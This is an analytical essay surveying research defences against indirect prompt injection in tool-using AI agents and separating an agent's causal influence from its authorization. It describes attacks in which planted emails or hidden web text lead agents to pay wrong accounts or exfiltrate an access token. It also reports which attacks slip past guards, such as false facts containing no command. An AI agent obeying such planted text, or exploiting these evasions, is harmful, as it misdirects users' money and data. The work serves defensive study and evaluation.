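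*Responsibility for influencing others*, by Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, reports three experiments, each with 50 participants who rated responsibility from 0 to 10. In the first, five club members voted on a proposal that needed a majority. By the Chockler-Halpern formula, ignoring any influence between voters, each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1 if the vote is 3–2, 1/2 if it is 4–1 and 1/3 if it is 5–0. Participants' ratings fell by only about 0.07 points for each additional supporter. In the second experiment, which used gears in a toy instead of voters, ratings fell by 0.37 points per gear. The third, again with voting, found no clear effect of the size of the majority. Ratings need not be proportional to the formula, but these participants evidently did not think that extra supporters reduced anyone's responsibility much.

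Influence over others mattered more. In the third experiment, some voters were mentors who advised others before the vote. Mentors received an average rating of 8.29, compared with 7.32 for independent voters and 7.14 for the people the mentors had advised. In the first experiment, voters who knew that others could see their votes averaged 8.34 and those who did not know averaged 7.90, but this difference did not hold up in a follow-up analysis. If the finding about mentors carries over to AI, people may assign more responsibility to whoever instructed an agent than an equation with two symmetrical inputs would predict.

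*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tests such judgments more directly, with an AI agent instead of a club member. Its participants read about a person who sets an innocuous goal and an AI that pursues it by illegal means, then rate causality, blame and foreseeability separately. Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared people's judgments with formal measures for sequences of decisions by several agents. According to Sardianos and colleagues, Saxena's team found that no measure consistently matched those judgments.

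## Testing a proposed action by removing or weakening a source

People usually argue about responsibility after an event, but software can test for causation before an agent acts. After the agent proposes a tool call and before other software executes it, a guard program can remove or weaken one of the sources the agent read and check whether the agent would still make the same call. Security researchers built these guards to stop indirect prompt injection, not to settle disputes, so the tests have to run quickly and use little compute. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies similar interventions after a failure, when there is time to test each step.

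### Leaving out one source at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe a guard that checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. It divides the agent's context into the user's request, trusted material such as the developer's instructions, and untrusted spans, each of which holds the result of one tool call. When the agent proposes a privileged action Y, CausalArmor gives the request and every untrusted span a leave-one-out score:

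score of X = log P(Y | full context) − log P(Y | context without X)

A score of 0 means that removing X does not change the probability of the action. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 0.69 means that X doubles that probability.

Suppose an email tells the agent to pay a stranger. In this invented example, the agent makes the payment with probability 0.90 if it sees everything, 0.88 without the user's request and 0.001 without the email. The request scores 0.02 and the email 6.80. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a dominance shift. They found it in successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Without an attack, the request usually scored higher.

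Companies that sell access to large models generally don't let customers look up the probability of a given output. CausalArmor therefore calculates its scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, which processes the full context and all the reduced versions in one batch. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores had a correlation of 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. They could not check this for the closed models in their own tests, so they rely on the guard's success in stopping attacks. That is reasonable support for using the scores in a filter. In a dispute over a payment, though, the score would measure the email's effect on Gemma rather than on the model that made the payment.

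The guard divides each score by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the proposed call, so that long calls do not get larger scores. It then flags a span if

span's score > request's score − τ

where τ is a margin that the operator chooses. At τ = 0, the guard flags only spans that outscore the request. Raising τ makes it flag more spans, and eventually all of them. A low score for the request is not enough by itself, because an agent that has merely misunderstood its user also produces one.

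When CausalArmor flags a span, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the span, because the agent may already have adopted the attacker's goal. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

In case B of the invoice example, the account number appears only in the supplier's invoice. Removing the invoice makes that exact tool call almost impossible, so an honest invoice can easily score higher than the request. In case D, the email that substitutes another account gets a high score for the same reason. The scores therefore do not distinguish the requested payment from the theft, and the outcome depends on whether the rewriting model correctly identifies which account number to keep. Ahad and colleagues audited such signals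 because they can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

### The risk bound and the results

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds. They make two assumptions:

- With the untrusted text removed, the log-probability of the action the user wants exceeds that of any malicious action by at least β.
- After the rewriting, the untrusted text supports the wanted action more than any malicious one, by at least γ.

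The two gaps add up. At each step, the wanted action therefore leads every malicious action by at least β + γ, and no malicious action can have a probability above e^−(β + γ). Adding up these limits over M malicious actions and T steps gives

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is about 0.017. If β + γ is 3 instead, the limit is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

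The margin τ is not in the formula and affects only which spans the guard rewrites. If the guard misses an injected span, there is no reason to expect a positive γ. As evidence for the assumptions, Kim and colleagues point out that capable models complete most honest tasks and that rewritten spans get much lower scores. Both facts are consistent with the assumptions, but neither measures β or γ. M is also hard to count. Kim and colleagues define it as the number of malicious tools, but in case D the attacker uses the same tool as the user and changes only the account number, so M would have to cover every wrong account the agent might pay.

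The experimental results are better evidence. This table gives the figures for AgentDojo's standard attack, in which the injected text is written to look like an important message from the user.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with CausalArmor | Honest tasks completed, without and with CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3%, 0% | 89.4%, 82.5% |
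| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% |

Honest tasks took 22% to 30% longer with the guard. The two stronger models lost six or seven percentage points in usefulness, though Kim and colleagues describe the guard's overall effect on usefulness as small. On DoomArena, a benchmark in which another language model reads the conversation and tailors the attack to it, the guard cut successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the completion of honest tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

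### When either source would have been enough

Leave-one-out scores run into trouble in case C, where the user and the supplier ask for the same payment. Suppose that an agent pays with these probabilities, which are again invented:

| What the agent sees | Probability of the payment |
|---|---|
| The request and the email | 0.98 |
| The email only | 0.96 |
| The request only | 0.97 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

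The request scores log(0.98/0.96), or about 0.02, and the email scores log(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01, but removing both gives log(0.98/0.01), or about 4.58. The individual scores therefore understate how much the two sources mattered to the payment. The but-for test has the same well-known problem when either of two causes would have been enough alone.

CausalArmor would let the payment through at τ = 0, because 0.01 is less than 0.02. If we swapped the probabilities 0.96 and 0.97, it would flag the email. Whether the guard treats an honest reminder as suspect therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point between probabilities estimated by a different model. The mistake would probably do little harm here, since after the swap the agent would still pay with probability 0.96 without the email.

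CausalArmor observes three of the four rows and never tests the agent with both sources removed. Its two scores can still distinguish an agent that needs both requests from one that acts on either alone, because both scores are high for the first and near zero for the second. However, both scores would also be near zero for an agent that pays this supplier every month without being asked.

The same problem arises between documents. If two emails contain the same demand, removing either one leaves the other, so both can score near zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several spans, but they argue that one span is usually still decisive when the agent takes the privileged action. In their multi-step tests, the guard caught such attacks. For the worst case, they suggest testing groups of spans, perhaps with methods based on Shapley values.

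The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the gains of a group among its members. Here the sources are the members. We add them to an empty context one at a time, note how much each raises the log-probability of the payment, and average over every possible order. Two sources can arrive in only two orders:

| Order | Added by the request | Added by the email |
|---|---|---|
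| Request, then email | log(0.97/0.01) = 4.57 | log(0.98/0.97) = 0.01 |
| Email, then request | log(0.98/0.96) = 0.02 | log(0.96/0.01) = 4.56 |
| Average | 2.30 | 2.29 |

The averages add up to the joint effect of 4.58, apart from rounding. They fix the main defect of leave-one-out scores, since neither source gets a score near zero merely because the other was also present. The small difference between 0.96 and 0.97 also no longer matters much.

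Averaging also discards useful information. Suppose the cautious agent pays with probability 0.98 when it sees both requests and 0.01 otherwise. Each source then adds nothing if it comes first and 4.58 if it comes last, so each has a Shapley value of 2.29. These values are almost the same as for an agent that needs only one of the requests. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two agents, because they are 4.58 for the agent that needs both requests and about 0.01 or 0.02 for the agent that needs only one. An investigator should therefore keep all four probabilities as well as the averages.

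The probabilities also don't reveal preemption. An agent that consults the email only when the user is silent can have exactly the probabilities in the first table, so the email would receive half the credit even when it was an unused backup.

The division also depends on what we count as a source. If there are two reminder emails instead of one, and any one of the three messages is enough, each gets about 1.53. The user's share falls from a half to a third, although the user did nothing differently. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of sources. An exact calculation for ten sources needs 1,024 versions of the context, whereas leave-one-out scores need eleven. Researchers can sample orders at random instead, but this introduces some error.

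The empty context is another difficulty. If the probability in the bottom row were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the joint effect would rise from 4.58 to 6.89, and measuring such small probabilities takes a great many runs. It is also unclear what an agent with no request and no email is supposed to do. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) makes a related objection to removing steps from an agent's run, which is that removal puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally meets, so its behaviour there may tell us little. Mahale instead has the agent choose its action at that step again.

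### Weakening a document instead of removing it

Deleting a document also deletes the facts in it. An agent may fail to pay an invoice because it no longer has the account number, even if the invoice contained no instructions for the agent. AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues, tries to keep the document's facts and remove only its influence as a source of instructions.

He and colleagues call the quantity they would like to measure the control effect. It is the log-probability of a tool call given the full documents, minus its log-probability if the documents supplied only facts. This has the same form as CausalArmor's score. Since they treat the agent's model as a closed system that does not reveal probabilities, AttriGuard approximates the comparison with a second run:

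1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. AttriGuard prepares a second context. The user's task and the agent's past actions stay as they were, but a language model rewrites everything that the agent's tools returned.
3. The agent's own model chooses its next action from this second context.
4. If the proposed call survives, AttriGuard executes it in its original form. Otherwise, it gives the agent an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues with the user's task.

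Holding past actions fixed prevents a false alarm. If the second run started from the beginning, the agent might open the same invoices in a different order, and after several steps the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to any attack. With the same history, a difference at the current step most likely comes from the rewriting. But the test then covers only the current step. An earlier action that was influenced by a document remains in the history of both runs if it passed its own test.

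AttriGuard can rewrite the text in three stages. It first turns structured data into ordinary sentences, because models may treat text that looks like code as something to execute. It then changes direct address into reported speech, so an order to send a file becomes a statement that the text says someone should send it. Finally, it weakens claims that an action is necessary, for example by changing a statement that a payment is required to say that it is relevant.

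The main experiments used AttriGuard's stages only up to the change from direct address to reported speech. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only converted structured data, and none did when it also made this change. Adding the last stage made no further difference to security in that test and slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed.

A call survives if the second run contains a call to the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting. If the tool matches but the arguments do not, another language model is given the user's task, the original call and the alternatives from the second run, and judges whether the original call is still consistent with the task. This allows a differently worded memo line and should catch a changed account number. Requiring identical arguments instead cut the completion rate for benign tasks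 from 70.6% to 64.7%.

A simpler design would have the agent always act on the rewritten documents. When He and colleagues tried this, the agent completed only 61.8% of honest tasks, because the rewriting blurs details that tools need. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only to check proposed actions.

The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo, none of four kinds of static attack, which use fixed wording that does not adapt to the defence, succeeded against AttriGuard. AttriGuard about doubled token use for Llama but raised it only slightly for Gemini under attack, because blocking an attack early saves the tokens the agent would have used to carry it out. Runs took roughly three times as long.

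He and colleagues then tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The attacker knew how the defence worked, saw which calls it blocked, and had 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. It succeeded on four tasks (6.6%) with Gemini 2.5 and six (9.8%) with Llama 3.3. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase the figure for Gemini. In every successful case, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a particular website, which could look like a reasonable step in the user's task. The attacker's text did not have to command anything, so AttriGuard had little to weaken.

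In case C, the second context contains the user's order and a neutral report that the supplier has asked for payment. An agent that pays at anyone's request still pays, so AttriGuard executes the call. AttriGuard has compared a run containing both requests with something close to a run containing only the user's. It never tests the email alone, so it cannot show that the agent would also have obeyed the supplier. This may not matter to a firm that wants to stop thefts, but it means the test does not help a firm find out why its agent pays invoices twice.

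Case D is more worrying if the email contains no command and just states a false account number. After the rewriting, the email still contains that number, and the agent may well use it again. If the action survived the test, that would show only that the agent treats the number as information, which is what the attacker wanted.

A single second run can also give the wrong result by chance. In the example above, the agent pays with probability 0.97 when it sees only the request. If it chose at random according to that probability, 3% of honest payments would fail the test. In a task with 18 such calls, all of them would pass only about 58% of the time. To reduce the randomness, He and colleagues have the model pick its likeliest output wherever possible, but they still warn of false alarms in long tasks. With AttriGuard, Llama completed about 20% fewer honest travel tasks, which needed up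 to 18 tool calls.

### Testing the document without the request

MELON, which Kaijie Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, removes the other source, the user's request. As Kim and colleagues describe it, MELON compares the agent's decision with the one it would make without that request. If the agent makes much the same call without the request, MELON treats this as evidence that a document is controlling the agent and classifies the call as an attack.

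This reasoning works when the user's request and the document call for different actions. In case C, however, an agent that pays at anyone's request also pays on the email alone, so MELON would block a payment that the user had ordered. MELON would also miss an attack that works only in combination with the user's request. In case D, the agent might pay nobody unless the user asked for a payment, so the run without the request would contain no payment to match. This may partly explain why adaptive attackers did so well against MELON. He and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 82% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 after 200 attempts, and on 90% after 500.

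Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, vary both sources. Each time a tool returns new text, their guard can run the agent's next step under four conditions, without executing any calls:

- the user's request with the text as it arrived
- the user's request with a cleaned version of the text
- a fixed probe in place of the request, with the text as it arrived
- the probe with the cleaned text

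The probe asks the model whether the text is meant to direct the agent and, if so, toward what action. The guard then deletes the passages the model quotes as evidence, producing the cleaned version. These four conditions correspond only roughly to the four rows of the probability table, because they use a probe where the table has silence and a cleaned email where the table has no email.

AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm if the proposed action disappears when the agent sees the request with the cleaned text, and the action that the probe drew out of the text also disappears after cleaning. In one test, while the agent was arranging a lunch, a calendar entry contained an instruction to read and forward the user's email. The probe detected this at the first step, but AgentSentry raised no alarm because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It raised the alarm at the third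 step, when the agent proposed to read the email. AgentSentry can also raise an alarm if it finds a trend over three steps, or if the agent proposes an action that the probe drew out earlier.

In case C, the agent would still propose the payment after the email was cleaned, because the user's order is enough to prompt it, so the immediate alarm would not go off. The trend rule might still go off, since it doesn't require the proposed action to depend on the text. AgentSentry would then continue with the cleaned email, and the agent would still pay. Its four conditions could also reveal overdetermination, because the agent would propose the payment with the request alone and with the email alone, but not when both were absent. The alarm rule doesn't use that pattern, which Zhang and colleagues leave for later analysis of the run.

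On AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max. For each model, this is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. The guard did worse when the harmful action came long after the injected text, with 11 of 96 attacks succeeding. In a separate test, 2 of 19 attacks aimed at the guard's own mechanisms succeeded. Both supplied a false recipient as a plausible fact, like the false account number in case D. Neither contained an instruction for the guard to remove, so the cleaned text was identical to the original and every comparison came out the same.

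*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, which builds a causal graph from the record of what an agent saw, decided and did. It then calculates, without rerunning the agent, whether the harmful outcome would have happened if the injection had been blocked. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Hidden text on the page leads the agent through several ordinary-looking steps to create an access token and send it to an attacker. Each step might pass a check by itself, but the graph connects the theft to the hidden text and not to the user's request.

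The approach needs few calls to a language model, and Mothukuri and Parizi report that it outperforms defences that scan content. In case C, however, the answer depends on how the graph combines two sources that both lead to the payment. If the graph treats either source as enough, the payment would have happened without the email, but if it treats both as necessary, the payment would not have happened. An ordinary log is consistent with both graphs, so choosing between them requires an assumption or further tests.

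The methods therefore differ in which combinations of sources they test, and they treat an honest email that agrees with the user differently:

| Method | Email without the request | Request without the email | Neither | Result in case C if either request is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Tested on a substitute model | Tested on a substitute model | Not tested | Depends on a small difference between two low scores |
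| AttriGuard | Not tested | Approximated by weakening the email | Not tested | Allows the payment |
| MELON | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Blocks the payment |
| AgentSentry | Approximated with a probe | Approximated by cleaning the email | Approximated with both changes | Allows the payment, perhaps after an alarm |
| CausalTrace | Not tested | Calculated from a graph | Not tested | Finds no attack if the graph is right |

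### Results from a later comparison

Zhang and colleagues also tested the earlier guards on AgentDojo, each with the same three models. Each model has an average over three kinds of attack, and the ranges below run from the lowest of these averages to the highest. An intervention on an honest task counts as a false alarm.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Interventions on honest tasks | User's tasks completed under attack |
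|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 0% | 40–58% |
| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 45–66% | 48–56% |
| AttriGuard | 1.5–7.3% | 21–26% | 68–75% |
| MELON | 1.0–1.9% | 14–24% | 28–41% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 2–5% | 72–82% |

CausalArmor did much worse in these tests than in those of Kim and colleagues, who found attack success rates below 1% on AgentDojo. The substitute model might explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues found that Gemma worked especially well as a substitute for Gemini, which comes from the same company, while the later tests used models from OpenAI and Alibaba. But CausalArmor had also worked well with Claude, so the substitute model can't explain all of it. The many false alarms are consistent with the problem in case B, where a legitimate document gets a high score because it supplies a necessary detail.

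Scope may partly explain the difference for AttriGuard. AttriGuard checks tool calls, so He and colleagues excluded attacks that change only what an agent writes. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack from their tests, in which hidden text in hotel reviews made a travel agent recommend a particular hotel. In that case, AttriGuard would have no tool call to block, and CausalArmor would have no privileged action to score.

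The comparison comes from the developers of a competing defence, so it is not a neutral replication, and the tests they chose were bound to suit their own guard. All the agents in these studies also ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The rates could be quite different for newer models, which may resist the old attacks better and may weigh a user's request against an email differently. A firm that wants to use any of these tests as evidence about its own agent would have to repeat them on that agent's model.

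## Causing an action and authorizing it

CausalArmor, AttriGuard and similar guards measure how much a document influenced a tool call, but a firm that has lost money usually wants to know whether the user permitted the call. A source has influence over an action if changing or removing the source would change the action, or at least its probability. A source has authority over part of an action if the principal has permitted it to determine that part.

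### Influence without authority, and the reverse

In case B, the agent can't pay the supplier without the account number on the invoice, so the invoice is a but-for cause of the payment. But the supplier gains no right to choose whom the firm pays. If a line at the bottom of the invoice asked the agent to send $500 to a consultant, the user's request would not cover that payment, even though the agent needed the account number from the same page. Influencing an action is therefore not enough to authorize it. In case D, the attacker's email determines where the money goes, and nobody permitted that either.

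Influence is not necessary for authority. If the agent in case E overlooks an entry on the list, that entry has the user's authority but no influence. Similarly, if an agent in case C ignores its user and acts only on the supplier's email, the user's order has no influence on the payment. The firm should probably replace that agent, but the user did authorize the payment.

Some security researchers now build this separation into their designs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, treat choosing an action and authorizing it as separate decisions. They apply the same principle to messages between agents: "Communication therefore does not imply authority". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's planning steps, retrieved documents and model-written arguments can all come between the user's request and the action.

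### What a user can delegate

A user can leave a source to settle a value, a condition or the whole choice of action.

| What the user delegates | Example | What the source may settle | What remains unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | Pay this supplier's invoice | The supplier's account number | Paying anyone else |
| A condition | Write to Alice if the page is in English, otherwise to Bob | Which of the two gets the message | Writing to Carol |
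| The whole choice | Do whatever this list says | Which actions the agent takes | Very little |

A delegated value can be wrong. The user in case B wants the money to reach the supplier, so an invoice with any number other than the supplier's real account number is mistaken or forged. An entry on the list in case E can't be wrong in this way, because the user set no standard apart from the list itself.

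A delegated condition also has a right answer, but the author of the source may be able to change that answer. A French page doesn't meet the condition just because someone has written on it that it is in English. But if the page's owner translates it into English, the condition is met and a message to Alice is authorized, even if the owner translated it only to get that result.

A user's instruction may not make clear what the user is delegating. "Pay the account on this invoice" could mean "pay the supplier, whose account number is on the invoice" or "pay whatever account number is printed there". If the number is forged, the payment is authorized only on the second reading. Few people would mean the second, but a log of the run contains only the user's words, not which reading the user intended.

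He et al. exclude what they call pure explicit delegation from the attacks that AttriGuard is meant to stop. In these cases, the user explicitly lets content that an attacker can edit fully determine the action or critical argument that the attacker wants. Excluding these cases and attacks that change only the text an agent writes removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

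The exclusion is reasonable for case E, where a causal test would correctly show that the agent was following its user. But no sharp boundary separates this case from ordinary errands. He and colleagues acknowledge that the more a user leaves to documents, the less additional influence an attacker needs, and that causal attribution cannot verify whether the documents are authentic. A firm that lets its agent handle invoices with few instructions therefore gets less protection from such a test, although it may need more.

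### When information changes the decision

AttriGuard relies on a distinction between supplying information and taking control, and so does Anthropic's rule that Claude should treat instructions in documents as information. This distinction doesn't match the grammatical one between statements and commands. A command can be legitimate, as in case E, and a statement can change what the agent does as completely as a command can.

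Suppose the agent is about to pay an invoice when it finds an email from the supplier that reads, "We issued this invoice by mistake and have cancelled it." The email contains no instruction. A sensible agent would hold the payment and tell the user, who would be glad it did. Now suppose that someone who wants the firm to fall behind on its bills sends the same sentence in the supplier's name. The email influences the agent in the same way, but it has a different author and its statement is false.

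The few attacks that got past AttriGuard also relied on information, such as a hint that a website had more details. He et al. argue that the attribution was correct, because visiting the site could plausibly be part of the user's task. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it also means that a causal test can give a correct result even when the attack succeeds.

The definition of a suspicious call has the same difficulty. A call is "observation-driven" if it requires more influence from outside text than the user's task warrants. Rerunning the agent can show how much the text influenced the call, but not how much influence the task warrants, which is a question of permission.

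Another way to separate information from control is to ask what the agent would do if it learned that the text was false. An agent that uses an account number because it believes the number is the supplier's would stop using it. An agent that pays because a document contains an instruction to pay might continue, since a command is neither true nor false. This test works better than one based on grammar, but its result is unclear for the many injections disguised as messages from the user. An agent that obeys one of these may wrongly believe that the user wrote it, in which case the attacker gained control through false information.

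The distinction between false data and commands matters less for authorization than the design of these guards implies. An agent can send money to someone the user never chose because it relied on a false account number or because it obeyed someone else's command. It is more useful to ask whether the user left that detail for the agent to fill in and, if so, whether the agent filled it in correctly.

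How much to trust a source's information is a separate question from whether the source caused or authorized an action. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool more than content from a low-quality website. But a bank's lookup tool may be completely reliable about account numbers and still have no authority to choose a payee.

### The confused deputy

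Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy told a story he described as nearly true. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. A user could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write files there.

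The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging information. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler was supposed to use only the user's authority when it wrote debugging information, but it had no way to specify this to the operating system. The user could therefore influence which file the compiler wrote to by naming one they had no authority over, and the compiler used the company's permission to open it.

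Case D works the same way. The attacker's email supplies the account number, and the user's access to the bank supplies the power to pay. The bank checks that the agent may make payments from the firm's account, which is true. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found this weakness in three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its amount or account number, is authorized.

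Hardy's first remedy was to let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging information in a file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and could not give it one for the billing records.

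The remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler had separate code for writing statistics and writing debugging information, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model processes the user's words and the email together, and its output doesn't reliably show which one a given argument came from. Someone must also know the right account before granting a capability. If the user gives the agent permission to pay one particular account, case B becomes case A, and the agent no longer needs to get the account from the invoice.

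### The same action with a value from a different source

Because influence and authority are different, a guard that measures influence may treat ordinary delegation as an attack. Most evaluations can't show whether this happens. When they compare an attack with an honest run, the outside text, the action and its authorization all change together, so any of the three could explain a change in the guard's score. Ahad and colleagues designed a study to separate these factors.

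The first analysis covered 29 privileged decisions from 25 honest tasks in a benchmark. The user's request had more influence than the outside text in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the value the action needed, but in only 17% when the agent had to get the value from a tool. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. Still, the result casts doubt on CausalArmor's assumption that the user's request is normally the main influence on honest privileged actions.

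These tasks differed in many other ways, so Ahad and colleagues also constructed 24 cases in which they could change one thing at a time. There were six each about sending money, sending email, inviting someone to a calendar event and adding someone to the messaging service Slack. In one version of each case, the user supplied a required value, such as Alice's account number, and in another, a legitimate tool returned the same value. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect stayed the same.

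The score, a reconstruction of CausalArmor's, was the influence of the user's request minus that of the untrusted text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Ahad and colleagues calculated it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Gemma 3 12B. Moving the value from the user's request to the tool's result lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models. That value accounted for 99.7% of the change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma.

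They then compared the authorized action with an unauthorized one of the same type, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. This also lowered the score on average, so the score contains some information about attacks, but the harmless change of source lowered it more.

| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score when only the source of the value changed | 1.18 | 1.01 |
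| Average fall in score when the action became unauthorized | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases in which the change of source moved the score farther | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Authorized actions flagged at a threshold of zero | 30 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Unauthorized actions flagged at a threshold of zero | 36 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Unauthorized actions flagged at a threshold with no false alarms | 12 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

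A guard that never flagged an honest action in these cases would therefore miss 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change the result, and none completely separated the authorized actions from the unauthorized ones.

The direction of the main result is unsurprising, since a leave-one-out score measures where the support for an action came from, and moving a necessary value should change it. The size of the effect is more informative because it shows that ordinary delegation can outweigh a real violation. However, the size depends on the researchers' choice of cases, in which a required value could come from either source. They also supplied the unauthorized actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to propose them. The study therefore doesn't show how often such confusion would occur in practice.

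Another limitation is that Ahad and colleagues had to rebuild CausalArmor's score from the published description, because the code for that part was not available. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 3.4% of attacks succeeded against their version. Kim and colleagues reported 0.29% for the original, averaged over all their models and attacks. Attacks rarely succeeded against either version, so the criticism is still relevant, but an error rate from one may not apply exactly to the other.

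Ahad and colleagues also cite Agent-Sentry (not the AgentSentry guard of Zhang and colleagues) and ARGUS. Agent-Sentry reports honest actions that resembled attacks because their arguments came entirely from untrusted text. ARGUS points out that benchmarks often assume the user has specified everything. Such a benchmark would make an influence-based guard look better than it is.

### From scores to blocked payments

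A later step can correct a poor score, so Ahad and colleagues also tested complete guards. One of these, AgentWatcher, finds the text that most influenced an action and has a language model judge it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher separated authorized from unauthorized actions fairly well, flagging 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 24 of each. In a separate test on 200 inputs, turning AgentWatcher on cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also cut completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

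AttriGuard automatically passes tool calls that reappear unchanged in its second run and sends most others to a language model for review. Ahad and colleagues ran 240 tests with authorized actions and 240 with unauthorized ones.

| What AttriGuard did | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Let the call through automatically | 70 of 240 | 138 of 240 |
| Sent the call to review | 169 of 240 | 101 of 240 |
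| Blocked the call at review | 112 of 169 | 86 of 101 |
| Blocked the call overall | 113 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

The reviewing model blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it received and 66% of the authorized ones, but more than half of the unauthorized actions never reached it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 47% of authorized actions and 36% of unauthorized ones. The confidence interval for this difference includes zero, so the tests don't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind of action more often.

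AttriGuard did better in live runs, where the agent could continue after a block. Ahad and colleagues chose 14 benchmark tasks and ran each with no added text, with text that agreed with the user, and with text that conflicted with the user. They ran each combination five times with AttriGuard on and five times with it off, for 420 runs in total. When the text conflicted with the user, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorized outcome occurred in 38 of 70 runs without it and 47 of 70 with it, although that improvement could be due to chance.

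AttriGuard reduced the authorized outcome less when the text conflicted with the user than when it agreed, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One reason is that the agent can continue after an action is blocked. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the agent didn't achieve the authorized outcome in any of those cases. The agent may struggle to recover from a mistaken block because AttriGuard's warning describes the correct action as an attack.

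The live runs also exposed a fault in the tested version of AttriGuard. After an intervention that left the agent with only empty results, AttriGuard could skip its check on the next group of tool calls. This left 18 of 168 privileged calls unchecked. Fifteen of these did what the user had authorized, two produced the unauthorized outcome and one did neither. Only two unauthorized outcomes occurred in all the runs with AttriGuard on, so both apparently came from these unchecked calls. A small patch restored the check.

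These results are encouraging for AttriGuard, but the live study used only 14 tasks and one fixed piece of conflicting text. A determined attacker would adapt the text to the guard.

Ahad and colleagues also found that task completion is a poor measure of whether the agent respected the user's permission. Thirteen of the 420 runs passed the benchmark's success test even though the authorized outcome had not occurred. In another experiment, three models regenerated a single privileged decision, and the rest of the original run continued unchanged. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task usually still succeeded even though the new action or its immediate effect differed from the original. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the right tool, so checking only the tool's name would not have revealed the difference.

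### Influence as a reason to look more closely

The guards' developers can reply that they never meant an influence score to determine authorization. CausalArmor uses the score to decide which text to rewrite, not which payments to refuse, so the agent should still be able to pay an honest invoice that CausalArmor has flagged. Kim and colleagues write that CausalArmor "should not be treated as a standalone safety solution" and recommend combining it with other measures, including asking the user to confirm high-risk actions. The AttriGuard paper likewise suggests that the guard could ask the user about a flagged call instead of blocking it.

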